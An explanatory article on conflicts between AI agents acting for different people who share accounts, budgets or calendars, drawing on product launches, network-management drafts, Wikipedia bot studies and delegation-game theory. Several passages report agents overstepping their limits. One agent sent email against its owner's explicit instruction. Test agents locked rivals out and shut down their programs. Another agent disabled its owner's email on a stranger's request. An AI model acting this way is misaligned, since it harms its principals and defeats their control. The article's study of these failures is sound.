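# Conflicts between AI agents acting for different people in one household or organisation, and how they are resolved

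## Agents, principals and the things they share

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as paying a bill, booking a flight, cancelling a subscription or moving a meeting. In 2026 such agents became consumer products, and two people who live together, or two departments of one firm, can now each have their own. They often share a bank account, budget or calendar that both agents can change. One agent may then undo what the other has just done, even though each is following its instructions. A typical case is a payment that one agent schedules and the other cancels.

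An agent's *principal* is the person or department it acts for. Its *mandate* is what the principal has authorised it to do, with limits on money, time and scope. Software can enforce some of these limits. Muse, Meta's personal agent, pays through a service called Link. Stripe, the company behind Link, says that at shops that do not accept it, Muse gets a single-use virtual card that works only for the purchase the user approved. Other limits are only instructions in plain English. Moneywise's *‘Mommy is talking to her robot’* reports that Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive and mother of seven, gave one of her agents access to her inbox but told it never to send email on her behalf. When she later complained about an email she didn't want to write, the agent sent one anyway. That agent had exceeded its mandate, and Genet knew which agent to correct. Conflicts are harder to resolve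 when both agents stay within their mandates.

A *shared resource* is an account, budget, calendar, device or file that more than one agent can change. Two agents that can only read a calendar cannot conflict over it. Connections within a single product can differ in what they allow. ChatGPT can connect to US users' financial accounts to help them understand their spending, which requires only reading. Its plugin for Apple's iCloud calendar can also update events, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. An agent with a read-only view of a bank account may still be able to act on it if it can sign in to the bank's website as a customer would.

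A *conflict* occurs when two agents cannot carry out all their actions, or reach all their goals, as their principals instructed. It can arise even when nobody has made a mistake and the principals agree on everything they have discussed. Some conflicts are clear from the instructions, while others appear only once the agents start to act.

### Three arrangements

People who share things can also share an assistant. ChatGPT used to offer group chats, where several people talked to one assistant. OpenAI kept each member's personal memory out of those chats, and began to retire the feature on July 9, 2026. Firms still share assistants. A company can put one agent into a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, where OpenAI lets it reply to relevant follow-up messages in a thread. If users give a shared assistant incompatible orders, it receives all of them, so it has the information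 it needs to notice the conflict and ask about it.

Genet's household has the reverse arrangement, with many agents and one user. An agent named Claire tracks groceries and orders replacements, three others (Clark, Dan and Chloe) help with legal and administrative paperwork, Sylvie prepares lessons for the children, and another team writes software. Bonifacic reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026) that users will soon be able to control several Dots too. Agents with the same user can still get in each other's way. For example, Claire and Sylvie might both order the same textbook. Genet can settle this with one instruction, because both agents work for her and only her wishes count.

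Neither remedy is available when several agents each serve a different principal. Ana's agent has only Ana's instructions, and Ben's agent has only Ben's, unless someone passes the information on. If the instructions conflict, no single person's wishes decide the matter.

Current products lead people into this third arrangement. OpenAI restricts each account to the person who created it and tells anyone else to sign up separately. In an Enterprise workspace, each member can create one personal dot, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A couple who both want a dot will therefore have two, and a department of thirty may have thirty. Research on a single assistant with several users is still useful here, but it addresses an easier problem because that assistant can read all the instructions at once.

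### What agents can do in late 2026

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, and for the first time to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases without a prompt, depending on which accounts the user has given it access to (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). It can also sign in to websites with saved logins (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations.

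Several of the uses in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are household chores. A dot catches an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another example, it notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. US subscribers can store a card for purchases in a feature called Wallet. Before the dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's product release log, *Note de lansare*.

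Meta's Muse does much the same work. It books travel, fills out forms, negotiates for its user and keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* reports that users can connect it to calendars, payments, smart-home functions, email and shopping. Members of a household share most of these. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also has a personal agent. Its *Claude Duet* handles a user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups, though it is still a research preview with a waiting list.

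Dots have been on by default for eligible Enterprise workspaces since November 18, 2026, unless an administrator opts out. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also describes specialist dots for organisations and a link to Microsoft's Agent 365. A related product, ChatGPT Work, can perform a task once, on a schedule, or when an event occurs, and it can watch connected apps for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. With such triggers, two agents can react to each other with no person watching. A change made by the first agent sets off the second, whose response sets off the first again.

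The controls that the companies describe apply between one user and that user's own agent. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) tells users to define what a dot may do on its own, and lists custom rules and a separate check before the dot acts. Muse asks its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. It also works behind a second system, Sentinel, which distinguishes read access from write access, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* explains. These are sensible measures against an agent that misreads its own principal, but they do less to prevent conflicts with another person's agent. If Ben's agent asks Ben whether it may cancel a payment that would trigger a bank fee, Ben will probably say yes, and he might not learn from the request that the payment was for Ana's car.

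The companies' public materials also do not cover the case of two people's agents on one account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index lists articles on shared and delegated Outlook calendars and on sharing recurring work with a team, but none on two dots acting for different people on the same account. Meta's announcement does not mention the case either. Meta promises that each Muse runs on a dedicated computer that nobody else's agent can reach. That protects Ana's passwords and data from Ben's agent, but it does not affect what happens at the bank, where both agents have valid logins.

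The gap extends beyond the two companies. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab are working on agents loyal to the consumer. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* sets out their first use cases, from researching a purchase to returning it. These all involve only one consumer agent, and the project leaves dealings among several agents for future investigation.

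TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, an opinion piece that draws on reporting by Axios, says that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley are taking steps to restrict AI agents that log in to customers' accounts and seem to do more than the customers asked. It concedes that there is no confirmed epidemic of emptied savings accounts. The banks are worried about agents that overstep their own customers' wishes, and a bank that guards against this could still let through two obedient agents with opposite orders.

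People without agents also have a stake in what agents do. Daniel Zhang, chief of staff at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in Axios' *AI moves into family life* that when one person in a home takes up AI, it affects everyone in the household. A partner with no agent can find that a payment has been cancelled. Having two agents adds a further difficulty, since the second may restore the payment within seconds, before either person has noticed.

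### The household example

Ana and Ben are an invented couple with a joint bank account that holds $2,000. Each has an agent and a separate budget for the costs they have agreed to pay.

Ana looks after the car insurance. Her agent has scheduled a $640 payment to the insurer from the joint account. If it does not go through by the due date, the insurer will charge $150 to reinstate the policy, and that fee comes out of Ana's budget.

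Ben looks after the account. He has told his agent to keep the balance at $1,500 or more, because the bank charges a $12 fee when it drops lower, and that fee comes out of his budget.

Paying the insurer would leave $1,360, which is $140 below Ben's minimum, so Ben's agent cancels the payment. On its next check, Ana's agent finds no payment scheduled and the due date closer, so it schedules the $640 again. Ben's agent calculates the same balance and cancels again. Nothing in either mandate would stop the cycle.

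The insurer also accepts two instalments of $320 for a surcharge of $15, which would come out of Ana's budget. The first instalment would leave $1,680 in the joint account. Suppose the second is due after Ana's and Ben's next salaries have arrived, so that it does not bring the balance below $1,500 either.

In the terms above, Ana and Ben are the principals and the joint account is the shared resource. One mandate is to pay the insurance on time, and the other is to keep the balance at or above $1,500. These mandates conflict because the account holds $2,000, and a single payment of $640 would reduce it to $1,360.

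The example assumes that both principals have let their agents act on these matters without asking first, and that neither agent has seen the other's instructions at the start. It also assumes that the bank's systems accept an order to schedule or cancel a payment from either agent. This does not settle whether Ben, or an agent acting for him, had any right to cancel a payment that Ana had set up.

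### The company example

A firm has $4,000 left on a budget line that two departments share, and each department has an agent that can place orders. The department heads, who speak for their departments, are the principals, and the budget line is the shared resource. Each agent has a purchase to make that fits within the $4,000, but the two purchases together exceed it.

Neither agent cancels anything here. Each can look up the remaining budget, find $4,000 and correctly conclude that there is enough money for its own order. But the money can run out between one agent's check and its purchase.

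The two departments also share a superior, such as a finance director, who can tell both of them which purchase goes first. Ana and Ben have no such superior in their household, so they have to reach an agreement with each other.

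## The kinds of conflict and how they arise

Ana's and Ben's agents reverse each other's actions, while the two departments' agents never change each other's orders but run out of money. Telecoms engineers have had to deal with these different kinds of conflict for years, because several automatic controllers often share one mobile network's settings. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) divides conflicts between agents into five types.

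Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress posted on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The four authors, who work at Huawei, the University of Oulu and Viavi Solutions, posted this first version on June 10, 2026. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on December 12, 2026 unless they renew it. They wrote it for network management, but their types of conflict apply to any agents that can change the same things.

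Even an agent that can only read and report can cause a conflict through the agents that rely on it. For example, a budgeting assistant might give a payment agent an outdated bank balance, and the payment agent might then overdraw the account.

### Five types

Two instructions directly contradict each other when no plan, order of events or extra money would make it possible to follow both. In the draft's example, one instruction limits a mobile cell's data rate to below 5 megabits per second, and another requires more than 8 from the same cell. At home, Ana might tell her agent to keep the bedroom at 21 degrees overnight while Ben tells his to keep it at 17.

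More often, according to Janz and colleagues, two goals are in tension but not mutually exclusive. Their example is a minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost. More bandwidth usually costs more, but it is generally impossible to tell in advance whether a particular minimum and maximum are compatible. This type covers trade-offs between aims, such as speed and reliability, and competition for a limited resource, such as the $4,000 the two departments share.

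The conflict between Ana and Ben also belongs here, although their instructions seem to contradict each other. The single payment would take the account below Ben's minimum, but the two instalments would satisfy both instructions. The single payment would also have satisfied both if the account had held $2,140.

Clashes of order arise when two agents act on the same thing and the result depends on which goes first, or on whether they act at once. Janz and colleagues liken two controllers changing the same piece of network equipment to two programs updating the same database. Suppose a joint account holds $2,000 on the first of the month. One agent moves everything above $1,500 into savings, and the other pays a $300 phone bill. If the bill is paid first, the account ends the day at $1,500. If the transfer happens first, it ends at $1,200 and the bank charges its $12 fee.

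Agents can also interfere with each other without acting on the same thing. In the draft's example, a controller tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature elsewhere in the network cancels the gain. In a household, one agent might open a skylight every evening for fresh air while the heating agent burns more gas to keep the room at 20 degrees. In an office, a purchasing agent might switch to a cheaper supplier that delivers in ten days while a sales agent keeps promising customers delivery in three. Janz and colleagues consider these side effects the hardest type to deal with, because the conflict occurs in the running system and not in anything written down.

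Finally, an agent can come into conflict with a standing rule that no agent set, which leaves it no other agent to bargain with. For example, a network agent may generate a policy that conflicts with one already built into a controller. A bank's daily transfer limit is another such rule, as is an office purchasing system's requirement for a second signature on every order. Some of these rules come from the other principal. If Ben set up a monthly transfer to savings years before he had an agent, the money will leave the account whatever Ana's agent proposes, and Ben's own agent may not know about the transfer.

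### Visible and emergent conflicts

*Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, a set of slides by Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) for a meeting in Vienna, also separates visible conflicts from emergent ones. Anyone who reads the instructions and plans side by side can see a visible conflict, while an emergent one appears only when the agents try to carry out all their instructions together. Of the five types, flat contradictions, standing rules and clashes of order are mostly visible, and competing goals and side effects are mostly emergent.

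They think that whether a conflict is visible before anyone acts matters more than its type when choosing a remedy. A program that compares plans in advance can find a visible conflict of any type, but it will miss an emergent one however well it works. For emergent conflicts, people need a way to try out the combined actions beforehand and check the results afterwards. Two conflicts of the same type can therefore need different treatment. If both departments file their purchase plans on Monday, adding them up shows that the total exceeds $4,000, but if each need comes up during the week, there are no plans to add.

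The draft's worked example involves a *slice*, a part of a network that an operator runs to guaranteed standards for a particular service. The operator raises the capacity of one slice, and several automatic functions respond at different speeds. The radio function takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, and another function immediately starts admitting more users. The function that reroutes traffic takes seconds or minutes to catch up, and meanwhile the neighbouring slice misses its targets. Every function has acted correctly, and an inspector would have found nothing wrong with any single request.

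The same thing can happen with money. One agent starts a transfer from savings that takes two days to arrive, and another pays for a holiday, counting on that money. The account then has too little money to cover a bill due on the first day.

Janz and colleagues say that emergent conflicts dominate live operation, but they give no figures, and networks are far more complex than a joint account. However, a network operator can read the instructions of all its own controllers, whereas nobody has Ana's instructions, Ben's instructions and a bank statement. Anyone who had all three would quickly find the conflict. Without them, it surfaces only after the first cancellation, as an emergent conflict would.

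### Conflicts of interest and miscoordination

Agents' actions can clash whether or not their principals disagree. In a *conflict of interest*, the principals want things that they cannot both have, and they would still want them after hearing all the facts. In *miscoordination*, the principals want compatible things, but their agents' actions clash. Even directly contradictory instructions can be a case of miscoordination. For example, Ana may have asked for 21 degrees because she thinks Ben gets cold, while Ben asked for 17 because he thinks Ana gets hot.

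Agents can clash even if they share every goal. Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999), in *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, traced one class of conflicts to scarce resources and interdependent tasks, which affect even fully cooperative agents. They added that the problem becomes more pressing when the agents belong to different users or organisations. In their approach, agents first try to rearrange their tasks, for example by promising not to use a resource during a certain period. If no arrangement is satisfactory, the agents may have to renegotiate their goals. Rearranging tasks can often resolve miscoordination, but a conflict of interest requires at least one principal to accept less.

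Ana and Ben have some interests in common and some that conflict. Neither wants a string of cancelled payments, but the full payment costs only Ben extra, and the instalments cost only Ana extra. Once their agents have stopped reversing each other, Ana and Ben still have to decide who pays the extra cost.

### The telephone precedent

Telephone companies met this problem long before AI agents existed. In the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let them sell *features*, such as call forwarding, on top of the basic service. Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, worked on what engineers call the feature interaction problem. Her *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) defines an interaction as one feature modifying or influencing another in determining how the whole system behaves. Common causes it lists include callers using their features to pursue conflicting goals, and competition for a shared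 resource.

*Secrets of Call Forwarding* (Zave, 1995) discusses a case with two subscribers. A father has told the telephone company to block calls from his home to a certain number. His child's friend sets their phone to forward calls to that number, and the child then calls the friend. If the switch checks only the number the child dialled, it puts the call through to the friend's line, which forwards it to the blocked number. The child is then talking to the person the father wanted to keep away, even though both features have done what their subscribers asked.

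Zave favours blocking the call, because she thinks responsible parents block numbers to keep their children from people they distrust. Her rule is that a blocked number should stop a call wherever it appears along the route. The argument for letting the call through is that the friend is entitled to forward calls, and the father may have blocked the number only to avoid a large bill, in which case the friend's parents would pay for the forwarded part.

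She reaches this answer by asking what situation the subscriber had in mind. She treats forwarding in the same way. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob's phone, and Bob forwards his to Carol's. If Alice has delegated her calls to Bob, they should go on to Carol's phone. If Alice is just sitting in Bob's office while he is away, they should ring in Bob's office. Her instruction is the same in both cases, so the switch cannot route the calls correctly without information about its purpose. Ben's $1,500 minimum has the same weakness. He set it to avoid a $12 fee, but his agent would enforce it in the same way if he were keeping the money for an operation.

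Zave also points out that some interactions are useful, and that most research on the subject wrongly assumes they are all bad. For instance, if one household agent cancels a trip, the other might cancel the cat sitter.

The comparison is limited because a telephone company that provides both features can write a rule for how they combine. But Ana's and Ben's agents may come from different companies, and the bank they both use is a third. Zave expected this kind of decentralisation to create new opportunities for features to interact.

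### How agents get into loops

Two agents can keep undoing each other's changes if both watch the same thing, each is instructed to restore the state its principal wants, and neither has a rule for when to stop. The loop is slow if they check the account once a day, but it can repeat many times a minute if they respond to every change. When the insurer's deadline arrives, the result depends on which agent happened to act last. Ana may owe $150 because Ben's agent checked the account at 11:58 and hers was due to check at 12:03.

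Telephone features also caused loops. In one of Zave's examples, Alice's office number forwards every call to a service that finds her. When she is in her office, the service sends the call back to the office number, which forwards it to the service again.

In another of her examples, Alice and Bob each turn on a feature that waits until both their phones are free and then connects them. When the phones become free, the two features call at about the same moment, and each finds a line in use. Both wait briefly, try again at the same time and fail again. Two calendar agents could fail repeatedly in the same way if each kept moving its principal's dinner to the time the other had just given up.

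Even a single agent can get into a loop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week laboratory study in February 2026 in which an agent was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers eventually restricted it to unread messages. A similar fix would not help Ana and Ben, since every cancellation gives Ana's agent a new reason to act.

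### The dispute over Wikipedia's bots

Researchers have disagreed about how common such loops are. They have studied Wikipedia, where volunteers run *bots*, programs that make routine edits. These bots follow fixed scripts and are much simpler than today's AI agents. But different people own them, they edit the same pages, and Wikipedia keeps a public record of every change. A *revert* is an edit that restores a page to an earlier version.

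Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, compared with 3 times for human editors. The bot average was 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one. The researchers concluded that well-meaning bots often undo each other's edits, sometimes for years. They suspected that this happened because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, told the Oxford Internet Institute that he found the conflicts surprising because the bots had the same goal and worked under the same rules.

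The averages are less striking than they seem because, as Tsvetkova and colleagues noted, bots edit far more than people do, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. The gap between the Portuguese and German bots disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of edits. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013, and the researchers believed the conflict they had observed stopped after that.

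Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most reverts between bots were not conflicts. They looked at 561,936 cases in seven language editions where one bot had reverted another on an article. In 93.9% of them, the reverted bot did not revert back. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. They classified 95.8% of the reverts as routine repairs to links.

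A typical link repair starts with a disagreement between people. An editor renamed Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old link to lead to the new title. Seven months later another editor changed the title back, and a second bot, DarknessBot, restored the link's earlier wording. This was recorded as one bot reverting another, although both were running the same code to do the same job. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks. Its owner had applied for permission, and Wikipedia's approval group had agreed that the links it removed were no longer needed.

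Both authors had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Halfaker still did, so they were defending a system they knew well. But they published their code and data, so others could check the result. Their classification relies on the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits, and a faulty bot may attach the wrong one. They identified 1.39% of the reverts on English-language articles as fights and accepted that they had probably missed some. Across all seven editions, at most 3.5% of reverts were identified as fights, left unclassified, or described by the bot itself as a revert. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a later study of four bots by Newcomb and Mangane, found some malfunctions but no conflict.

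The fights that Geiger and Halfaker did confirm have varied causes:

- Mathbot updated lists of mathematical articles every day and wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot came by every month or two and shortened them. The two reverted each other 41 times on one page between April 2010 and October 2012. Their owners had no fundamental disagreement, and it took more than two years for anyone to notice.
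- CyberBot II had a bug that made it delete references it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. They reached 41 reverts on one page in four days, and 396 across 15 pages.
- Editors agreed to rename a category, and an administrator gave Cydebot the new name but forgot to update the page that RussBot relied on. Each bot then moved the articles back to the name it had.
- Mathbot also linked to pages that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage links to. Its owner found these links useful, and the owners of other bots wanted them removed. Dozens of people argued for two months before they agreed to keep two separate sets of lists.

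Only the dispute over Mathbot's guidelines was a conflict of interest. The mix-up over the category is the kind most likely to happen at home. If Ana and Ben agree to pay the insurance in instalments and only Ana tells her agent, Ben's agent will keep following the old plan.

A count of reversals therefore does not measure conflict. Some reversals are useful, as when one agent cancels a restaurant booking because the other has moved the dinner. Conflict is more likely when two agents quickly and repeatedly undo each other's changes to the same thing, but someone still has to ask the owners whether they disagree. The count also misses conflicts like the one between the two departments, whose agents never reverse anything even though one department ends up without its purchase.

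### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Few documented cases from these two years show AI agents with different principals undoing each other's work. The closest is an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The researchers watched each group for up to four hours and ran 120 trials per model.

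This was a flat contradiction that anyone who had seen all three instructions could have spotted, but the agents saw only that their work kept disappearing. With every model tested, they soon treated the others as deliberate saboteurs and retaliated by locking them out of their accounts or automatically shutting down their programs. Some trials ended when one agent locked out the rest, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, agreed to a truce and asked for a human to step in. Mythos 5, one of the newer models, reached a truce in 98% of its trials. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or did not end.

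An agent with a customer's login at a bank has far less power than these agents had over their server, so similar sabotage may not occur in households. But a household agent could still make the same initial mistake. If Ben's agent keeps cancelling a payment, Ana's agent may mistake the cancellations for fraud or a technical fault and start looking for a way around them.

Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details of that case. In another of its tests, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it up to 30 requests a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

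The best-known incidents involving several agents were not conflicts between agents acting for different people. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) reviews three of them. In two, agents cooperated when they were supposed to work separately, and in the third, hackers split an attack into harmless-looking tasks for different agents. Shapira and colleagues studied agents with different owners on shared chat servers, but in the first failure they describe, an agent obeyed the wrong person. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to protect a secret, and it disabled its owner's email setup to do so.

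The lack of recorded household cases is weak evidence that they do not happen, because Dots have existed only since late September 2026 and loops are easy to overlook. The loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot went unnoticed for two years. If two agents sent a bank conflicting orders through valid logins, the bank would see a customer who schedules a payment, cancels it and schedules it again.

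## Why loyal, competent agents can still harm both principals

Bugs, outdated information and vague instructions caused many of the fights between Wikipedia's bots. Fixing all of these would not prevent two departments that share a budget from both ending up with much less than they could have had, even if each department's agent understands it perfectly and never makes a mistake.

### The budget game

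Suppose the two departments are Sales and Support. Each department's agent can request money from the shared budget line when a need comes up, or reserve money early so that the other agent cannot use it.

Each department's benefit from the budget can be scored from 0 to 4. If both agents request money only as needed, the money goes to the purchases that turn out to matter, and each department scores 3. If only one agent reserves money early, its department scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both reserve early, they commit most of the money based on guesses about future needs, and each department scores 1.

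| Sales' score, Support's score | Support's agent requests as needed | Support's agent reserves early |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales' agent requests as needed** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Sales' agent reserves early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sales' agent does better by reserving early, whatever Support's agent does. Sales gets 4 instead of 3 if Support's agent requests as needed, and 1 instead of 0 if Support's agent reserves early. Support's agent is in the same position, so both reserve early and each department gets 1. This is the game's only *equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither agent can do better for its department by changing only its own choice. Economists call this pattern of payoffs the Prisoner's Dilemma.

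More information would not help. Each agent could read the other's instructions in full and would still reserve early.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops a general theory of such situations. In a *delegation game*, the agents make all the choices, according to their own payoffs. The principals live with the results, which they may value differently than the agents do.

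In their introductory example, two passengers ride in separate self-driving cars, and each car can take the autobahn or a beach road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach road. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. Both cars take the autobahn and score 3 each, but the first passenger would have preferred the sea view. The passengers' own payoffs are 2 and 3, but would have been 4 and 6 if the first car had taken the beach road.

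Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of *control*, where an agent does not act as its principal would want, from problems of *cooperation*, where the agents work badly together. The car example has both problems, but better control alone would fix it. If the first car chose the route its passenger prefers, it would take the beach road and leave the autobahn to the other car. In the budget game, control is already perfect, but the departments still lose out.

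### Four measures

Each kind of problem can come from the agents' goals or from how well they pursue them. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

- **Individual alignment (IA)** is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. To compare them, Sourbut and colleagues shift each set of payoffs by a constant and divide it by its overall size, *m*, which is larger when the payoffs vary more between outcomes. If u′ is the agent's rescaled payoffs and û′ the principal's, then IA = 1 − ½ m(û′ − u′). Identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite ones score 0.
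- **Individual capability (IC)** is how close an agent comes to the best response to what the other agents are doing. If it misses a fraction ε of the difference between its worst and best available results, then IC = 1 − ε.
- **Collective alignment (CA)** is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other's. The formula compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the agents' average payoff: CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σm) · m(μ − u′ᵢ). Here μ is the imaginary agent's rescaled payoffs, and the fraction gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences.
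- **Collective capability (CC)** is how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieve. Let w⋆ be the best average payoff they could reach and w₀ the average in their worst equilibrium. Agents that respond perfectly as individuals then reach an average of at least w₀ + CC × (w⋆ − w₀).

In the budget game, individual alignment and individual capability are both 1 by assumption. Collective alignment is about 0.11 with the version of *m* used in the paper's simulations. It is low because the departments agree only that 3 each is better than 1 each. Collective capability describes how the agents play, so it does not depend on the payoffs. It is 0 if both reserve early and 1 if both request as needed.

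The definition of individual capability fits cooperating agents poorly. When both agents request as needed, each takes a 3 when it could get a 4. That is the worse of its two available responses, so taken literally, the definition gives it an individual capability of 0. But the main theorem uses individual capability only to set the baseline that the agents would reach without cooperating.

### Perfect control is not enough

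Lemma 2, one of the paper's first results, is that principals can lose almost everything even when each has perfect control of their agent. The loss is measured against the range between the principals' average payoff if everyone somehow got their favourite outcome at once and their average payoff if everyone got their worst. For any positive number x, however small, there is a game with two agents, two actions each, perfect individual alignment and capability, and only one equilibrium, in which the principals lose a share 1 − x of that range.

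The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 1. The principals average 1 − x/2 if their agents cooperate, but only x/2 in equilibrium, a loss of 1 − x. Dividing the budget game's scores by 4 gives the case where x is 0.5. Each department gets 0.25 instead of 0.75, losing half the payoff range. If x were 0.02, each would get 0.01 instead of 0.99.

The lemma shows that such games exist, but not how often households or firms face them. The dispute over Ana's insurance, for instance, may not have this structure.

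Giving the agents similar preferences does not guarantee a good result either. Another lemma uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two players each name an amount of money. Both receive the lower amount, except that whoever named it gets a small bonus at the other's expense. Each player gains by naming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest amount allowed. As the number of possible amounts grows, collective alignment (how similar the players' preferences are) approaches 1, but so does the share of the range that the players lose.

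Less loyal agents would serve both departments better in the budget game. If each agent cared about the average of the two departments' scores instead of its own department's score, requesting as needed would be its best choice whatever the other did, and each department would get 3. By the paper's formula, such an agent has an individual alignment of only about 0.47 with its own department. But neither department head would want to be the only one with such an agent, because the other department's loyal agent would reserve early and leave her department with nothing.

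### A limit on the loss

The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' *regret*, the gap between the best average they could have had and the average they get. A hat marks quantities that belong to the principals, n is the number of principals, and σ stands for what the agents do:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R(σ)

The right-hand side adds up losses from different causes:

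- (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) is the possible loss from agents that want something different from their principals. It counts more for principals with strong preferences, whose payoffs have a large size m̂ᵢ. K is a constant that converts a difference in overall size into a difference in the payoff from a single outcome.
- (w₀ − w_ε) is the possible loss from individual mistakes. It compares the agents' worst equilibrium when they respond perfectly, w₀, with the worst result when each misses its best response by its own ε.
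- (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) is the possible loss from poor cooperation.
- r\* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. Each principal has a ratio rᵢ = m̂ᵢ/mᵢ, the strength of her preferences divided by the strength of her agent's, and r\* lies between the smallest and largest of these.
- R(σ) is a remainder for agents that give the principals the wrong relative weights. It disappears if all the ratios are equal, and with a suitable choice of r\* it also disappears if the agents' preferences are identical.

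Most of this drops out in the budget game. The agents' payoffs are the same as their departments', so individual alignment is 1, every ratio is 1 and the remainder is 0. They make no mistakes, so w_ε equals w₀, which is 1. The best average is 3. What remains is:

regret ≤ (1 − CC) × (3 − 1) = 2 × (1 − CC)

With no collective capability, the limit is 2, which is exactly what each department loses by getting 1 instead of 3. The departments lose nothing when collective capability is full.

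The limit applies to the average, so it does not protect either department individually. If collective capability is 0.5, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 2, which would still hold if one department got 4 and the other got 0.

It also uses the best result the agents could actually reach as its standard. The ideal average in the budget game is 4, but the departments cannot reach it because they cannot both have the whole budget. Agents could not remove this kind of shortfall however skilfully they cooperated, and a separate result in the paper links it to collective alignment.

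An agent's mistakes can do more harm when it interacts with other agents than when it acts alone. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives everyone their ideal outcome, but in which agents that fall slightly short of their best responses can end up close to the worst outcome. Many games are less fragile, and the paper gives a tighter limit on the harm for games where small mistakes keep the agents near an equilibrium.

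The theory does not specify how agents come to cooperate. Commitments, communication, norms and institutions would all count as collective capability. According to the paper, reserving early is the right move in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and more cooperative agents would already have turned the situation into a different game. For example, a rule that blocks early reservations removes the choice that causes the problem.

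Another solution is for both departments to use the same agent. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) analyses an intermediary that all the players authorise to act for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this intermediary can choose the outcome that is better for both, because each player still does at least as well as she could guarantee herself alone. This result does not carry over to two agents that choose separately.

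### Cooperating agents can weigh their principals wrongly

Even agents that cooperate perfectly may not produce the best result for their principals. If all the agents are fully aligned and capable, both individually and together, the outcome will be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. But there are usually many such outcomes, and the agents may choose one that leaves one principal much worse off to make another slightly better off.

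This can happen because individual alignment compares preferences only after rescaling them. An agent can therefore care twice as much as its principal about everything and still get a perfect score.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents have stopped undoing each other's work and now choose the option with the lowest combined cost. Paying the insurance at once costs Ben $12, while paying in instalments costs Ana $15. But Ben worded his instruction so emphatically that his agent counts each of his dollars twice. His agent still ranks the options as he does, but the agents now compare 24 with 15 and choose the instalments, so the couple pays $3 more than necessary.

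The mistake would not have mattered if Ana's agent had also counted her dollars twice. Under the paper's condition, the ratio of the principal's strength of preference to the agent's must be the same for every principal-agent pair. In 100,000 simulated games, principals could lose out when these ratios differed, even when the agents' regret and misalignment were both zero.

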